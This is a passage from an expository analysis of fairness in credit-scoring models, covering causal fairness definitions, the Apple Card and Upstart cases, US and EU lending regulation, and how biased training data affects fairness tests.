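Defenders of causal methods have several replies. Kusner and colleagues treat a change of race as shorthand for many specific changes, even if nobody could make them all at once. *Identifying Causes of Test Unfairness* (2026) summarizes a 2011 proposal by Greiner and Rubin to change only the decision-maker's perception of race. In a well-known experiment of this kind, résumés with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. This approach makes sense for an employer reading résumés, but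 there is no such perception to change when a credit model receives no names or photographs. Sen and Wasow describe race as a "bundle of sticks" and study one component at a time, such as neighbourhood. Their approach can measure the effect of an address, but critics would say this is not the effect of race.

Mossé and colleagues accept that race can't change by itself. They compare it to the colour red, which is a summary of shades such as crimson and scarlet. Changing an object from red to blue always means replacing one shade with another, and changing a person's race likewise means changing some of the features that constitute race. Researchers must state which features those are, so others can dispute the list.

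Leavitt (2026), in *Which Effect of Race?*, shows that this choice can change a finding. In a reanalysis of an experiment on Spanish-language campaigning, Hispanic voters favoured Hispanic candidates when the candidates' other traits varied with ethnicity as they do in society. When those traits were the same for all candidates, the preference disappeared. Leavitt argues that both are valid causal effects, so a researcher needs a substantive reason for choosing one.

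Path-specific counterfactual fairness lets an auditor choose which causal paths count as unfair. An auditor who thinks that Berkeley's applicants chose their departments freely can hold each person's department at its actual value and test only the direct path from sex to admission. Another auditor, who thinks that schools had steered women away from some fields, would also count the path through department as unfair. An essay in Phenomenal World (2019) objects that such methods still treat race as a variable that can be switched on and off in a causal diagram. That objection is correct, so the methods don't answer Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, but they do show which paths two auditors disagree about.

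### The Apple Card complaints

Apple and Goldman Sachs launched a credit card in August 2019, and the bank set the credit limits. That November, the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson complained on Twitter that his limit was 20 times his wife's. *Apple Card algorithm sparks gender bias allegations against Goldman Sachs* (Telford, 2019) reported that the couple filed joint tax returns and lived in a community-property state, where spouses generally share what they acquire during the marriage. In *About the Apple Card* (Heinemeier Hansson, 2019), his wife Jamie wrote that they shared all their accounts, that her credit score was higher than his and that she had never paid late. Apple's representatives had told her, "It's just the algorithm." Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak said his own limit was ten times his wife's.

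RAND's *Did No One Audit the Apple Card Algorithm?* (2019) pointed out that the bank's defence was unawareness. The bank's chief executive, Carey Halio, said it didn't know applicants' gender or marital status. According to MacRumors (2019), she added that an outside firm had helped check the process for unintended bias.

Halio also identified a possible proxy. Many people with surprisingly low limits had only supplementary cards on a spouse's account, so they had little credit history of their own. Wieczner and Morris note in *The Apple Card's Algorithm Goes Both Ways on Women's Credit Limits* (2019) that this could disadvantage married women. But Wieczner received a $20,000 limit, while her husband, with almost the same credit score, got $7,500.

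The complainants were relying on individual fairness, because they regarded spouses who shared their finances as equally creditworthy and so saw any large difference in their limits as unfair. The accusation of sexism also implied a counterfactual claim, that Jamie Heinemeier Hansson would have received a higher limit if she had been a man. Comparing her with her husband can't establish this, because their credit histories may have differed too. *Counterfactual Situation Testing* (2025) proposes comparing a complainant with people whose records resemble the one she would have had as a man.

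The New York State Department of Financial Services' *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) found no policies that treated women differently. A regression on nearly 400,000 applications from New York also showed that men and women with "equivalent credit characteristics" had similar outcomes, which is a form of conditional parity. The department found no unlawful discrimination, but it criticized the bank's customer service and lack of transparency.

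The two sides disagreed because they measured similarity differently. The complainants compared households, while the department compared individual credit records. Spouses in the couples who complained typically had different credit scores. Sometimes only one was named on the mortgage, or one had several cards and the other had one. The department called it a misconception that sharing finances entitles spouses to equal terms. Even so, within days of the complaints, the bank had raised the limits of Jamie Heinemeier Hansson and Wozniak's wife to match their husbands'.

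Like any test of conditional parity, the regression's result depends on which variables it controls for, but the New York State Department of Financial Services' report gives neither the list of controls nor the size of any remaining gap. If the controls included credit history, the regression would have hidden any disadvantage women faced because their mortgages and cards were in their husbands' names. A lender can lawfully consider credit history because it helps to predict default, but the department warned that lawful credit scores can perpetuate past discrimination. Before the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, for example, women typically needed a male co-signer.

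Under the original definition of counterfactual fairness, the limit given to a woman with a thin credit record was unfair if, as a man, she would have had a fuller record and therefore a higher limit. Under the path-specific version, it might still be fair if the couple had freely chosen whose name to put on each account. The regression couldn't show whether the limit was fair under either definition, because it compared women with men who had similar records and didn't examine how they got those records.

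## How lenders choose a definition, and what the law requires

US regulators have long expected lenders to test their scoring models for discrimination but have never prescribed an exact test. Black and colleagues interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, outside vendors and regulators about what lenders do. Everyone who worked for a lender subject to fair lending law said it had a team and a formal procedure for this work. Beyond that, practice varied so much that one engineer wasn't sure they had seen any two institutions test their models and look for alternatives in the same way. The sample included no one from a small lender or a state regulator, and interviewees may have described their own compliance work too favourably.

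### How a model passes through review

A review usually begins with a risk rating. Models that approve loans or set interest rates get the closest scrutiny because they affect customers most directly. Reviewers then go through the model's variables, combining unawareness with a search for proxies. Many lenders keep lists of red variables, which may not enter a model, yellow ones, which need more analysis, and green ones, which have a clear and defensible connection with credit. Some reviewers also check statistically whether a variable is highly correlated with a protected trait.

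Lenders also test their riskiest models for disparate impact, usually with the adverse impact ratio or the standardized mean difference. They disagree about how large a gap must be before they investigate further.

One lawyer's institution instead compares the default rates that a model predicts for each group with the group's historic default rates, and considers the model low-risk if it doesn't make the historic disparity worse. In the running example, the new score predicts that 20% of group A and 40% of group B will default, the same rates as in the lender's records. This institution would pass the score, while a lender that used the adverse impact ratio would get 0.5 and start looking for alternatives.

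The historic test is a weak form of calibration, because it requires predictions to be right only on average within each group. It protects a lender from blame for differences in risk that its model predicts accurately. But, like calibration, it would also allow a model that gave everyone in group B the same score, leading the lender to refuse them all. It also omits the question of alternatives, which is the last step of the legal inquiry.

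### Guessing group membership from surname and address

To compare groups, a lender must know who belongs to them. Mortgage applicants may disclose their race, but lenders offering other kinds of credit generally don't have this information. Many estimate it from an applicant's surname and address, using a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding.

Suppose 30% of people with an applicant's surname belong to B and 70% to A. Nine of every 10,000 members of B live in her neighbourhood, compared with one of every 10,000 members of A. Multiplying the figures for each group gives 0.3 × 9 = 2.7 for B and 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 for A. The estimated probability that she belongs to B is therefore 2.7 ÷ (2.7 + 0.7), or 79%. The calculation assumes that, within each group, people's surnames are unrelated to where they live.

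Mistakes in these estimates can make a gap look smaller or larger than it is. Suppose the lender in the running example assigns 200 members of each group to the other one. If the mistakes are random, the approval rates appear to be 72% and 48%, and their ratio is 0.67 instead of 0.5. But members of B who live among members of A may be richer than the rest of B. If the lender approved all 200 misclassified members of B and only 80 of those from A, the rates would appear to be 92% and 28%, a ratio of 0.30.

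Lenders adopted the method widely after the CFPB published a paper on its own use of it, which many took as tacit permission. Black and colleagues argue that this also gave lenders a reason not to ask borrowers about their race. Lenders have no comparable method for most other traits, such as disability. One engineer said that firms had little interest in testing beyond race and sex because regulators seemed satisfied.

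### Searching for a less discriminatory alternative

If the test shows a gap, many lenders look for a less discriminatory alternative, meaning another model that serves the same business purpose with smaller group differences. The usual method is to retrain the model without one variable, check whether the gap narrows, and repeat for each of the other variables. This produces only 20 alternatives for a model with 20 variables. It also fails when two variables carry the same information, because the model can use either one when the other is missing.

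Testing every combination of 20 variables would take more than a million models. A few lenders instead train thousands of candidates with different variables and settings, then choose the one with the smallest gap among those that perform within 1 to 2% of the original model. Because that model is selected from thousands, its smaller gap may be partly due to luck, so the lender should check it on data not used to choose it.

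The size of the tolerance matters as much as the number of candidates. Suppose a new model in the running example approves the same 800 applicants from A but 500 from B, of whom 426 repay. The adverse impact ratio rises from 0.5 to 0.625, while profit falls from $240,000 to $236,000, or 1.7%. A lender with a 2% tolerance would accept this model, but one with no tolerance would reject it. If the lender instead measures performance by the share of correct decisions (approved repayers and refused defaulters), the new model is better, because that share rises from 78% to 79.6%. The lenders in the study used several performance measures, including accuracy and forecasts of lost revenue.

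A former regulator told Black and colleagues that several companies accepted no loss of performance. Two outside specialists thought this was inconsistent, because lenders routinely let a model deteriorate before they rebuild it. One gave the example of a 2.5 or 5% decline. This comparison makes it harder for a lender to claim that a tiny loss would damage its business, even though lenders could answer that they tolerate deterioration because rebuilding a model is expensive, while choosing a weaker model at the outset saves them nothing. Executives make the final decision, and they can reject the fair lending team's advice and accept the legal risk.

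Many lenders also separate the people who build models from those who test them. Only the testers see data on race, because lenders fear that using it to build a model would be disparate treatment. At one firm, testers could tell modellers to change a model but couldn't show them the results, so the modellers didn't know what to change. Another firm gives its modellers a tool that estimates disparities without revealing anyone's race. The firm limits how often they can use it, because someone who ran it 150 times might work out the demographic information.

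Several interviewees said this separation is impractical for complex models. Some lenders now let one team do both jobs, but compare groups only after the modellers have built the best-performing model. Others use group data only to choose among finished models, which lawyers at one firm accepted because it kept the data at "arm's length" from the modelling. A lawyer at another lender said the lender often didn't test models that used ordinary credit data, partly because it wasn't sure what it would change.

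### The Upstart monitorship

Upstart is a US lending platform whose machine learning model uses unconventional data, including where applicants went to college. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, reported that using such data led lenders to charge people who had attended minority-serving colleges more than otherwise similar applicants. Upstart disputed the findings. That December, the company, the advocacy group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund agreed to have the law firm Relman Colfax monitor the model independently.

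Before the tests began, Upstart stopped grouping colleges by their students' average admission-test scores and used graduates' average income instead. It also adjusted for lower incomes among graduates of minority-serving colleges, which it defined as those with at least 80% of students from one racial group. If graduates of these colleges earn $40,000 on average and graduates of other colleges earn $50,000, Upstart would treat a minority-serving college whose graduates earn $44,000 (10% above its group's average) like a college in the other group whose graduates earn $55,000. Like ranking applicants within their own group, this adjustment changes which applicants count as similar.

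In *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), the monitor, Relman Colfax, found no evidence that any single variable was a close proxy for race, sex or national origin. A close proxy is a variable that is useful to the model solely or largely because it correlates with the trait. Some variables could predict whether a borrower was 62 or older, but the monitor found no evidence that this was the main reason they were useful. Its method could not rule out proxies that the model created internally by combining variables.

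The monitor nevertheless found that the model approved Black applicants at a significantly lower rate. The monitor treated a gap as practically important if the adverse impact ratio was below 0.90, a stricter threshold than the four-fifths rule. It stressed that such a gap isn't unusual in credit models and doesn't by itself show a violation, but the finding required a search for alternatives.

The monitor varied the model's settings and combinations of variables and found an alternative that would have narrowed the gap. Upstart had updated its model before the analysis was complete, so the monitor recommended a procedure for future versions instead of that alternative. Upstart adopted nearly all of the recommendations and agreed to reject alternatives that would create significant new gaps for other groups. But the two sides couldn't agree on how to decide whether an alternative performs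 well enough.

The monitor wanted to estimate the likely range of the existing model's performance and accept any alternative whose estimated performance fell within it. Upstart wanted to estimate the difference in performance between the two models directly, along with the uncertainty in that difference. These methods can lead to opposite conclusions because two models tested on the same applicants tend to do well or badly together.

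Suppose the existing model scores 0.800 on some measure of performance and the alternative scores 0.795. Each score has a standard error of 0.005, so the existing model's range is about 0.790 to 0.810, and the monitor would accept the alternative. If the errors in the two scores have a correlation of 0.98, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.005² + 0.005² − 2 × 0.98 × 0.005²) = 0.001

The difference of 0.005 is five times as large as this, so it is almost certainly real, and Upstart would reject the alternative.

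Upstart argued that it needed the most accurate predictions possible because the lenders and investors who fund its loans are highly sensitive to accuracy. The monitor replied that even a real difference in accuracy may be too small to matter. Developers optimize the existing model for the chosen performance measure, so alternatives will often score slightly lower. A lender that insists on equal performance may therefore rarely or never adopt one, and the monitor warned that even elaborate testing could become "window-dressing". Upstart said its stricter approach could still reduce disparities substantially, but the monitor hadn't verified this.

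The monitor's estimates of the business effects were mixed. An alternative could predict default about as well as the existing model, but Upstart's model also predicts early repayment, which affects investors' returns. The monitor conceded that a court might side with Upstart, but thought a court or regulator might also require a lender to accept a larger loss of performance than the monitor had recommended.

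Upstart's method is better for establishing which model performs better, but it doesn't show whether the difference matters to the business. The monitor's range is also an imperfect test of that. If the range reflects sampling error, as in the example, testing the models on ten times as many applicants would narrow it to about 0.797 to 0.803. The alternative model would then fail, although adopting it would cost Upstart no more than before. A limit on lost profit would be a more direct test, but someone would have to decide how much profit a lender should give up.

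### The 2026 federal rule

The dispute over Upstart concerned a standard that was then part of Regulation B. Under the regulation's official commentary, a neutral practice with a disproportionate effect could be unlawful unless it met a legitimate business need that "cannot reasonably be achieved as well" by means with a less disparate effect. The CFPB deleted this passage in a rule it published on April 22, 2026. According to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026), the change took effect on July 21.

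The CFPB argues mainly from the wording of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which forbids discrimination "on the basis of" race and other traits. When the Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate-impact claims, it treated the words "otherwise make unavailable" as central because they refer to an action's effects. The CFPB argues that the credit act has no comparable words. It also says that the Federal Reserve Board, which wrote the original regulation, relied only on congressional reports, not the text of the law.

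It also worries that disparate-impact liability encourages lenders to adjust their policies to balance outcomes by race, which may conflict with the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, and that lenders will avoid innovative models because they can't predict the effects on each group. America's Credit Unions, a trade association, agreed in *Final Regulation B rule will provide clarity and protect consumers* that the change would reduce uncertainty and avoid discouraging inclusive credit programmes.

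Most of the roughly 64,500 public comments opposed the change. Critics cited a 1976 Senate report that said courts could consider the effects of a lender's practices and named *Griggs v. Duke Power* as a guide. They also noted that the credit act lets courts, when setting punitive damages, consider how far a violation was intentional, which suggests some violations are unintentional. The CFPB answered that this wording could distinguish degrees of intent, such as purposeful and reckless conduct. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* objects that the new reading contradicts 50 years of consistent authority from Congress, courts and regulators.

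The critics' best textual argument is that, in the same 2015 decision, the Supreme Court allowed disparate-impact claims under a second section of the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages and has no words about effects. The CFPB distinguishes that section because it contains an exemption for property appraisers that would be pointless if the law covered only intentional discrimination. But the CFPB acknowledges in a footnote that Congress added the exemption well after passing the original section, which makes the exemption weaker evidence of what the section first meant.

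Lower courts have given the critics some support. Two federal appeals courts found that the credit act allows disparate-impact claims, though the Supreme Court later vacated one of those decisions on other grounds. Two others assumed that it does without deciding the question. The CFPB replies that none of these courts analysed the act's text closely. The question remains open. Since a 2024 Supreme Court decision, judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law.

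The interviews give mixed evidence on whether disparate-impact liability makes lenders use race. Many lenders kept race data away from modellers to avoid disparate treatment, which counts against the CFPB's concern. But some used group data to choose among finished models. Part of the disagreement is whether this treats any applicant differently because of race, since the same final model scores every applicant.

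Several commenters also warned that intentional discrimination is especially hard to prove when a lender uses an automated model. The remaining ban on intentional proxies wouldn't help applicants harmed by an unintended proxy in a model. The CFPB responded that any such gap in protection was Congress's choice. Some lenders asked for confirmation that they could keep estimating applicants' race to test for disparities, but the CFPB declined to add guidance.

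The National Urban League's lawsuit, now before a federal court in Massachusetts, also challenges two other parts of the rule, according to Rouzer. One narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying for credit. The other restricts special purpose credit programmes, which offer loans to groups that would otherwise struggle to get them. For-profit lenders can no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who qualifies for these programmes. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* describes the case as the second lawsuit against the rule.

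### What housing law and state law still require

The CFPB's rule doesn't change the Fair Housing Act, so borrowers can still bring disparate-impact claims over mortgages and home-improvement loans. The Fair Housing Act generally doesn't cover credit cards, car loans or personal loans like those Upstart arranges. So mortgage lenders have a clear federal reason to look for less discriminatory alternatives, while a credit card company's obligation depends on state law and how courts read the Equal Credit Opportunity Act.

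Federal agencies have also retreated from enforcement. In April 2025 President Trump ordered them to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. The Federal Trade Commission has since stopped pursuing such claims, according to Berry's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (2026). The Department of Housing and Urban Development is investigating Wells Fargo's programmes to expand homeownership among households of colour. In November 2026 a coalition of states wrote to the bank opposing the investigation, the California Attorney General's Office reported in *Attorney General Bonta Supports Fair Lending Programs and Practices* (2026).

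Some states have continued to act on disparate impact themselves. In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student lender. Her office alleged that Earnest had failed to test its models for disparate impact, penalized Black and Hispanic applicants by using the average default rate at each applicant's college, and automatically refused some applicants because of their immigration status. The settlement requires Earnest to test its models and maintain internal controls. Using the college default rate raises much the same problem as Upstart's use of education data, since the lender judges applicants partly by how other people from their college have done.

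New Jersey has adopted its own disparate-impact rule, which the Mortgage Bankers Association is asking a federal court to strike down. The association argues that the rule pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices that federal law forbids (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). The CFPB has a similar concern. The search methods described in the interviews are relevant to the association's argument because a lender can reduce a gap by choosing different variables or settings without giving the model anyone's race.

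The interviews, which took place before the rule, suggest that banks would make more than minor changes to their compliance programmes in response to it. Lenders told Black and colleagues that they worried mainly about regular examinations by federal regulators, not lawsuits, and one institution's lawyer said it wouldn't review its models at all without the legal risk. One commenter told the CFPB that banks would hardly change their programmes, because states and private plaintiffs could still sue. State lawsuits may preserve some of the pressure on lenders, but a court case usually begins after someone has found evidence of harm, whereas an examiner can ask to see a lender's tests before anyone complains.

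## What each definition implies about the training data

The lender in the running example passed approval parity when it approved everyone and fails it under the new rule, although its 2,000 records did not change. Fairness tests evaluate decisions, so to judge the data, an auditor must also know or assume what the records were meant to capture and whether they captured it equally well for each group.

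### What lies beneath the records

Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, distinguish the qualities a decision should depend on, the records used as proxies for them, and the decision itself. For example, a college may want students with perseverance but have only their survey answers, and a lender wants people who repay reliably but has only credit files and payment records. Since nobody can observe the underlying qualities directly, an auditor has to make assumptions about them.

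Friedler and colleagues describe two opposing assumptions. Under "what you see is what you get", the records closely match people's underlying qualities. Under "we're all equal", groups have essentially the same qualities, so any gap in the records is a distortion. People can also adopt "we're all equal" without believing it literally. They may accept that groups differ today but attribute this to circumstances outside people's control, such as the quality of local schools, and conclude that decisions should ignore the difference.

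The labels in the running example are correct by assumption, but an auditor who had only the table couldn't know that, because the table would look the same in three different cases. The 60% repayment rate in group B might be accurate and unobjectionable. It might be accurate but the result of past exclusion. Or 800 members of B might have repaid, as in A, and the lender might have wrongly recorded 200 of them as defaulters.

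The right remedy depends on what one assumes about the records. Equalizing approvals between groups treats equally reliable people differently if the records are accurate, but if they understate group B's reliability, treating people with the same record alike repeats that error in the decisions.

Yeom and Tschantz (2018), in *Discriminative but Not Discriminatory*, consider both assumptions unrealistic in their pure form. They use α for the share of the recorded gap that is real. Repayment rates in the running example differ by 20 percentage points, so if α is 0.5, approval rates may differ by at most 10 points. This makes the disagreement precise, but α can't be determined from the data.

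### Three kinds of fault

*A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) argues that "biased data" is too broad a diagnosis to suggest a remedy. It separates three faults that arise before anyone builds a model. Historical bias corresponds to societal bias. Representation bias comes from sampling too few people from some group. Measurement bias comes from features or labels that are poor stand-ins for the real quantity, especially when they are worse for one group. For example, a factory that watches one group of workers more closely will record more mistakes by that group, even if its members make no more than other workers do.

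More data of the same kind can correct a sampling fault but not a measurement fault. Suresh and Guttag illustrate this with two imaginary engineers. One has a smile detector that misses more women's smiles than men's, and it improves when she collects more pictures of women. Her colleague has a hiring model that rates women lower than men. He collects more records of women too, but nothing changes, because his labels are ratings that people gave the candidates rather than the candidates' actual ability, and the new records have the same flaw.

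Assuming the records are accurate rules out measurement bias but not the other two kinds of bias. Even a proportional sample can include too few members of a small group for a model to learn much about them.

### What a failure suggests and what a pass leaves open

Yeom and Tschantz call it "disparity amplification" when the gap in decisions exceeds the gap in the underlying quality. The lender's new rule produces a 40-point gap in approvals, compared with a 20-point gap in repayment, so it amplifies the disparity even if every record is right. This happens because the rating identifies 90% of A's repayers but only 60% of B's. The lender needs more informative features, and correcting labels wouldn't help.

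Approval parity prevents amplification under any assumption, because it allows no gap in approval rates. But if the underlying gap is real, any rule that satisfies approval parity must make mistakes. Yeom and Tschantz proved that such a rule's average accuracy across the two groups can be at most 1 minus half the underlying gap, which is 90% in the running example.

Tests that use repayment labels can't detect errors in those labels. Suppose again that 800 members of B repaid and the lender recorded 200 of them as defaulters. A rule that approved exactly the recorded repayers, 800 from A and 600 from B, would refuse 200 reliable people, all from B. It would still satisfy equal opportunity, equalized odds, predictive parity and calibration, and would fail only approval parity.

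If the labels are correct, equalized odds ensures that the gap in approval rates between two groups can't exceed the gap in their base rates of repayment. When both groups have the same approval rate t among repayers and f among defaulters, the approval gap equals the base-rate gap multiplied by t − f. Predictive parity sets no such limit. A lender could satisfy it while approving 95% of group A and 5% of group B, a 90-point gap, if 80% of those approved in each group repaid.

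Calibration is an even weaker check on the data. Hurlin, Pérignon and Saurin (2024), in *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models*, observe that most machine learning models are designed to be calibrated, and will be if the other features reveal group membership well enough. Passing may therefore show only that the model has reproduced its labels, including any errors. Binns (2019), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, links calibration to the assumption that the records closely match reality. Failing is more informative, because it suggests that the features measure something different in each group or that the model lacks a feature that matters.

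Unlike the other definitions, counterfactual fairness requires a causal model of how the data came about, and a pass is only as reliable as that model. A failure doesn't necessarily mean that the data are wrong. In Kusner and colleagues' car insurance example, every car's colour was recorded correctly, but the prediction was unfair because it used colour to predict accidents without allowing for race.

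| Definition | What a failure suggests about the data | What else could cause it | What a pass can't rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval parity | Records understate one group's reliability or reflect past exclusion | A real difference in repayment; the choice of cutoff | Wrong labels; random selection in one group |
| Equal opportunity and equalized odds | Features are less informative about one group, or the sample has too few of its members | Different base rates or mixes of risk | Labels that are wrong for one group |
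| Calibration | Features or labels have different meanings in each group | A model that wrongly treats the groups alike | Wrong labels; a score too coarse to identify one group's repayers |
| Predictive parity | The same as for calibration | Different mixes of safe and risky borrowers above the cutoff | Wrong labels; an approval gap of almost any size |
| Conditional parity | The auditor's records omit something the lender considered | Unequal treatment by the lender | Bias in the listed characteristics |
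| Counterfactual fairness | Group membership has affected the features | A wrong causal model; a model that misuses accurate features | A wrong causal model; wrong labels |

### Predicting the group from the features

An auditor can also examine the features before anyone trains a model. In *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014) try to predict each person's group from the other features. They measure success by the balanced error rate, the average of the two groups' error rates. Guessing at random gives 50%. In the running example, the best guess is that high-rated applicants belong to A and low-rated ones to B. This is wrong for 20% of A and 40% of B, so the balanced error rate is 30%.

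This figure is related to approval rates. Suppose a rule approves a share a of group A and a share b of group B. Guessing that all approved applicants belong to A and all refused applicants to B gives a balanced error rate of (1 − a + b)/2. If the ratio b/a is 0.8 or less, then a is at least 1.25b, and the error rate is at most 1/2 − b/8. So if no method can predict the group with an error rate that low, no rule that approves a share b of group B can have a ratio of 0.8 or less. With b at 40%, the limit is 45%. The rating's 30% is well below this limit, so a rule with a low ratio, such as the lender's, is possible with these data.

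This certificate would cover every possible model, which a test of one model can't do. But an auditor can try only some prediction methods, and a better one might succeed where those fail. The test also ignores repayment. It would flag the loan table, which contains no mistakes, and clear a table whose features were random numbers.

Feldman and colleagues repair the data by changing the features so that both groups have the same distribution, while keeping the members of each group in the same order. They can also move the values only part of the way toward that distribution. The repair treats each feature separately, so it would miss features that reveal a person's group only in combination, like the store and district described earlier. *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a set of fact sheets on such methods, reports that the version in the AIF360 software toolkit allows only protected traits with two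 values.

Friedler and colleagues interpret this kind of repair as an attempt to reconstruct people's underlying qualities by assuming that the groups are equal. If B's lower repayment rate is real, the repaired data misrepresent the borrowers. On US mortgage data, the causal transformation proposed by Leininger and colleagues satisfied several fairness definitions at once. This shows that the transformation removed the gap, but it doesn't show that the gap was an error.

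### Recovering a good rule from faulty records

A fairness constraint can sometimes compensate for faulty data without anyone correcting the data. Blum and Stangl (2019) proved this for equal opportunity in *Recovering from Biased Data*. In a new example, groups A and B each have 1,000 applicants. The most accurate rule approves 500 from each group, of whom 400 repay, and refuses the other 500, of whom 100 would have repaid. But the records wrongly show half of B's repayers as defaulters.

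The records now show 200 repayers and 300 defaulters among the 500 members of B whom this rule approves. An algorithm that minimizes recorded mistakes will refuse them and everyone else in B.

Suppose the algorithm must also satisfy equal opportunity on the faulty records. The most accurate rule still does, because it approves 400 of A's 500 recorded repayers and 200 of B's 250, or 80% of each. The errors affected B's repayers at random, so they didn't change the share approved. The algorithm can refuse everyone in B only if it also refuses every recorded repayer in A. Refusing everyone in both groups would produce 750 recorded mistakes and the most accurate rule produces 550, so the algorithm chooses that rule.

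The general theorem also allows for people who are missing from the data. Let r be B's share of the population and η the share of each group for whom the most accurate rule is wrong. Let β₊ and β₋ be the shares of B's repayers and defaulters who remain in the data, and ν the share of B's remaining repayers with a wrong label. Equal opportunity recovers the most accurate rule if

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β₊(1 − 2ν) − ηβ₋] > 0

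(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β₋ − ηβ₊(1 − 2ν)] > 0

The upper condition ensures that refusing everyone looks worse than the most accurate rule, and the lower one does the same for approving everyone. Both hold for any amount of corruption short of total loss if B makes up at most a third of the population and η is below 1/4. In the example, the upper expression equals 0.2. If B had 4,000 members instead of 1,000, it would be −0.04, and the algorithm would refuse everyone in both groups.

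The theorem also depends on assumptions that an auditor can rarely check. The two groups must have equal true base rates, and the most accurate rule must approve the same share of each group and be wrong equally often in both. Group A's records must be correct, and the faults in group B's records must be unrelated to people's features. The proof also assumes unlimited data.

Small departures from these assumptions can matter. If all 250 mislabelled repayers in B were among the 400 whom the most accurate rule approves, the rule would approve only 150 of B's 250 recorded repayers, or 60%. It would then violate equal opportunity, so the algorithm couldn't choose it. If the base rates really differ, as in the running example, there is no error for equal opportunity to correct, and imposing it only lowers the lender's profit.

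Other constraints work for some faults but not others. If half of B's repayers were missing instead of mislabelled, equalized odds would also recover the most accurate rule. Equalized odds fails when they are mislabelled, because that rule approves 20% of A's recorded defaulters and 40% of B's. Blum and Stangl write that approval parity fails in both cases. This is true for missing repayers, since the rule would approve 50% of A but 40% of the people left in B. It seems to be wrong for mislabelled repayers, because the rule approves half of each group regardless of their labels.

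*How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) extends Blum and Stangl's result to arbitrary data distributions, provided that the most accurate rule is already fair and robust. This requirement is weaker than their full set of assumptions, but it still can't be checked from the faulty records alone.

### Tracing a failed test to a feature

Hurlin and colleagues start from a model that has failed a fairness test and look for the features responsible. They used records of 1,000 German consumer loans, 310 of them to women. About 35% of the women and 28% of the men had defaulted. When the researchers left gender out of their models, most passed statistical tests of several fairness definitions.

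They then trained a second decision tree, a model that sorts applicants through a series of questions, after slightly changing the permitted settings, such as the maximum number of questions in a row. The original tree had passed, but the new one failed almost every test. Both were trained on the same loans, so the data alone can't explain the failure. The researchers tried 891 combinations of settings in all and kept 33 trees that failed approval parity and had broadly similar accuracy. A test at the usual 5% level fails about one fair model in 20 by chance, so some of the 33 may be false alarms.

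To trace a failure, the researchers give every applicant the same value for one feature and repeat the test without retraining the model. If the model passes for at least one value, that feature is a "candidate variable". In the new tree, six features qualified, including credit history, savings and whether the applicant had a telephone.

Treating everyone as having no telephone was enough to make the tree pass approval parity. The probability that it would rank a random good borrower above a random bad one fell only from 0.839 to 0.833. Retraining the tree without a feature worked less well. Without credit history, it still failed approval parity, and without account status, the same probability fell to 0.673.

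The telephone feature correlated only weakly with gender and with default, so an auditor looking for obvious proxies would probably have missed it. The method finds where a gap enters the model but doesn't show that any telephone record was wrong. A pass means only that chance could explain the remaining gap, and passing is easier with just 310 women. The researchers tested these trees on the loans used to train them, though they repeated the exercise on a larger dataset with a separate test sample.

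### Article 10 of the EU AI Act

US fair lending law regulates lenders' conduct, while Article 10 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates the data themselves. The article applies to high-risk systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. Their data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the system's purpose. These requirements address sampling and measurement faults.

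Under Article 10(2)(f), providers must also examine the data for biases that are likely to affect people's health and safety, harm their fundamental rights or lead to discrimination prohibited by EU law, especially where a system's outputs influence its later inputs. A credit model's outputs can have this effect because its refusals determine whose repayments the lender will observe. Under Article 10(2)(g), providers must take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate these biases.

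Under Article 10, a bias therefore counts because of its likely consequences, and the article doesn't name a fairness definition that the data must satisfy. A provider couldn't defend the loan table just by proving that every entry was correct, since accurate data can still lead to prohibited discrimination. But the 20-point gap in repayment wouldn't be a violation by itself. The provider would have to consider how a lender would use the data and whether EU law would permit the resulting differences.

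These duties don't apply yet. They were due to begin in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published on July 24, amended the Act. According to Mills (2026) in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, the data governance duties are unchanged, but credit scoring and the other uses listed in the Act's Annex III now have until December 2, 2027 to comply.

The amendments also address missing group data. A new Article 4a, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, lets providers of high-risk systems process special categories of personal data, such as ethnic origin, in exceptional cases where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias under Article 10. They must have appropriate safeguards for people's rights. A European provider could therefore sometimes use recorded ethnicity, whereas many US lenders have to guess race from surnames and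 addresses.

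## Outcomes that are recorded wrongly or never observed

Suppose that 100 of group B's 400 recorded defaults in the running example are errors. These borrowers all had low ratings and repaid, but the lender credited their payments to the wrong accounts. The recorded repayment rate for low-rated applicants is still 40% in both groups, so an auditor would conclude that the score is calibrated. In fact, 340 of B's 600 low-rated applicants (56.7%) repaid.

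| | Group A | Group B, recorded | Group B, true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants who repaid | 80% | 60% | 70% |
| Share of low-rated applicants who repaid | 40% | 40% | 56.7% |
| Share of high-rated applicants who repaid | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Approval rate among repayers | 90% | 60% | 51.4% |
| Approval rate among defaulters | 40% | 10% | 13.3% |

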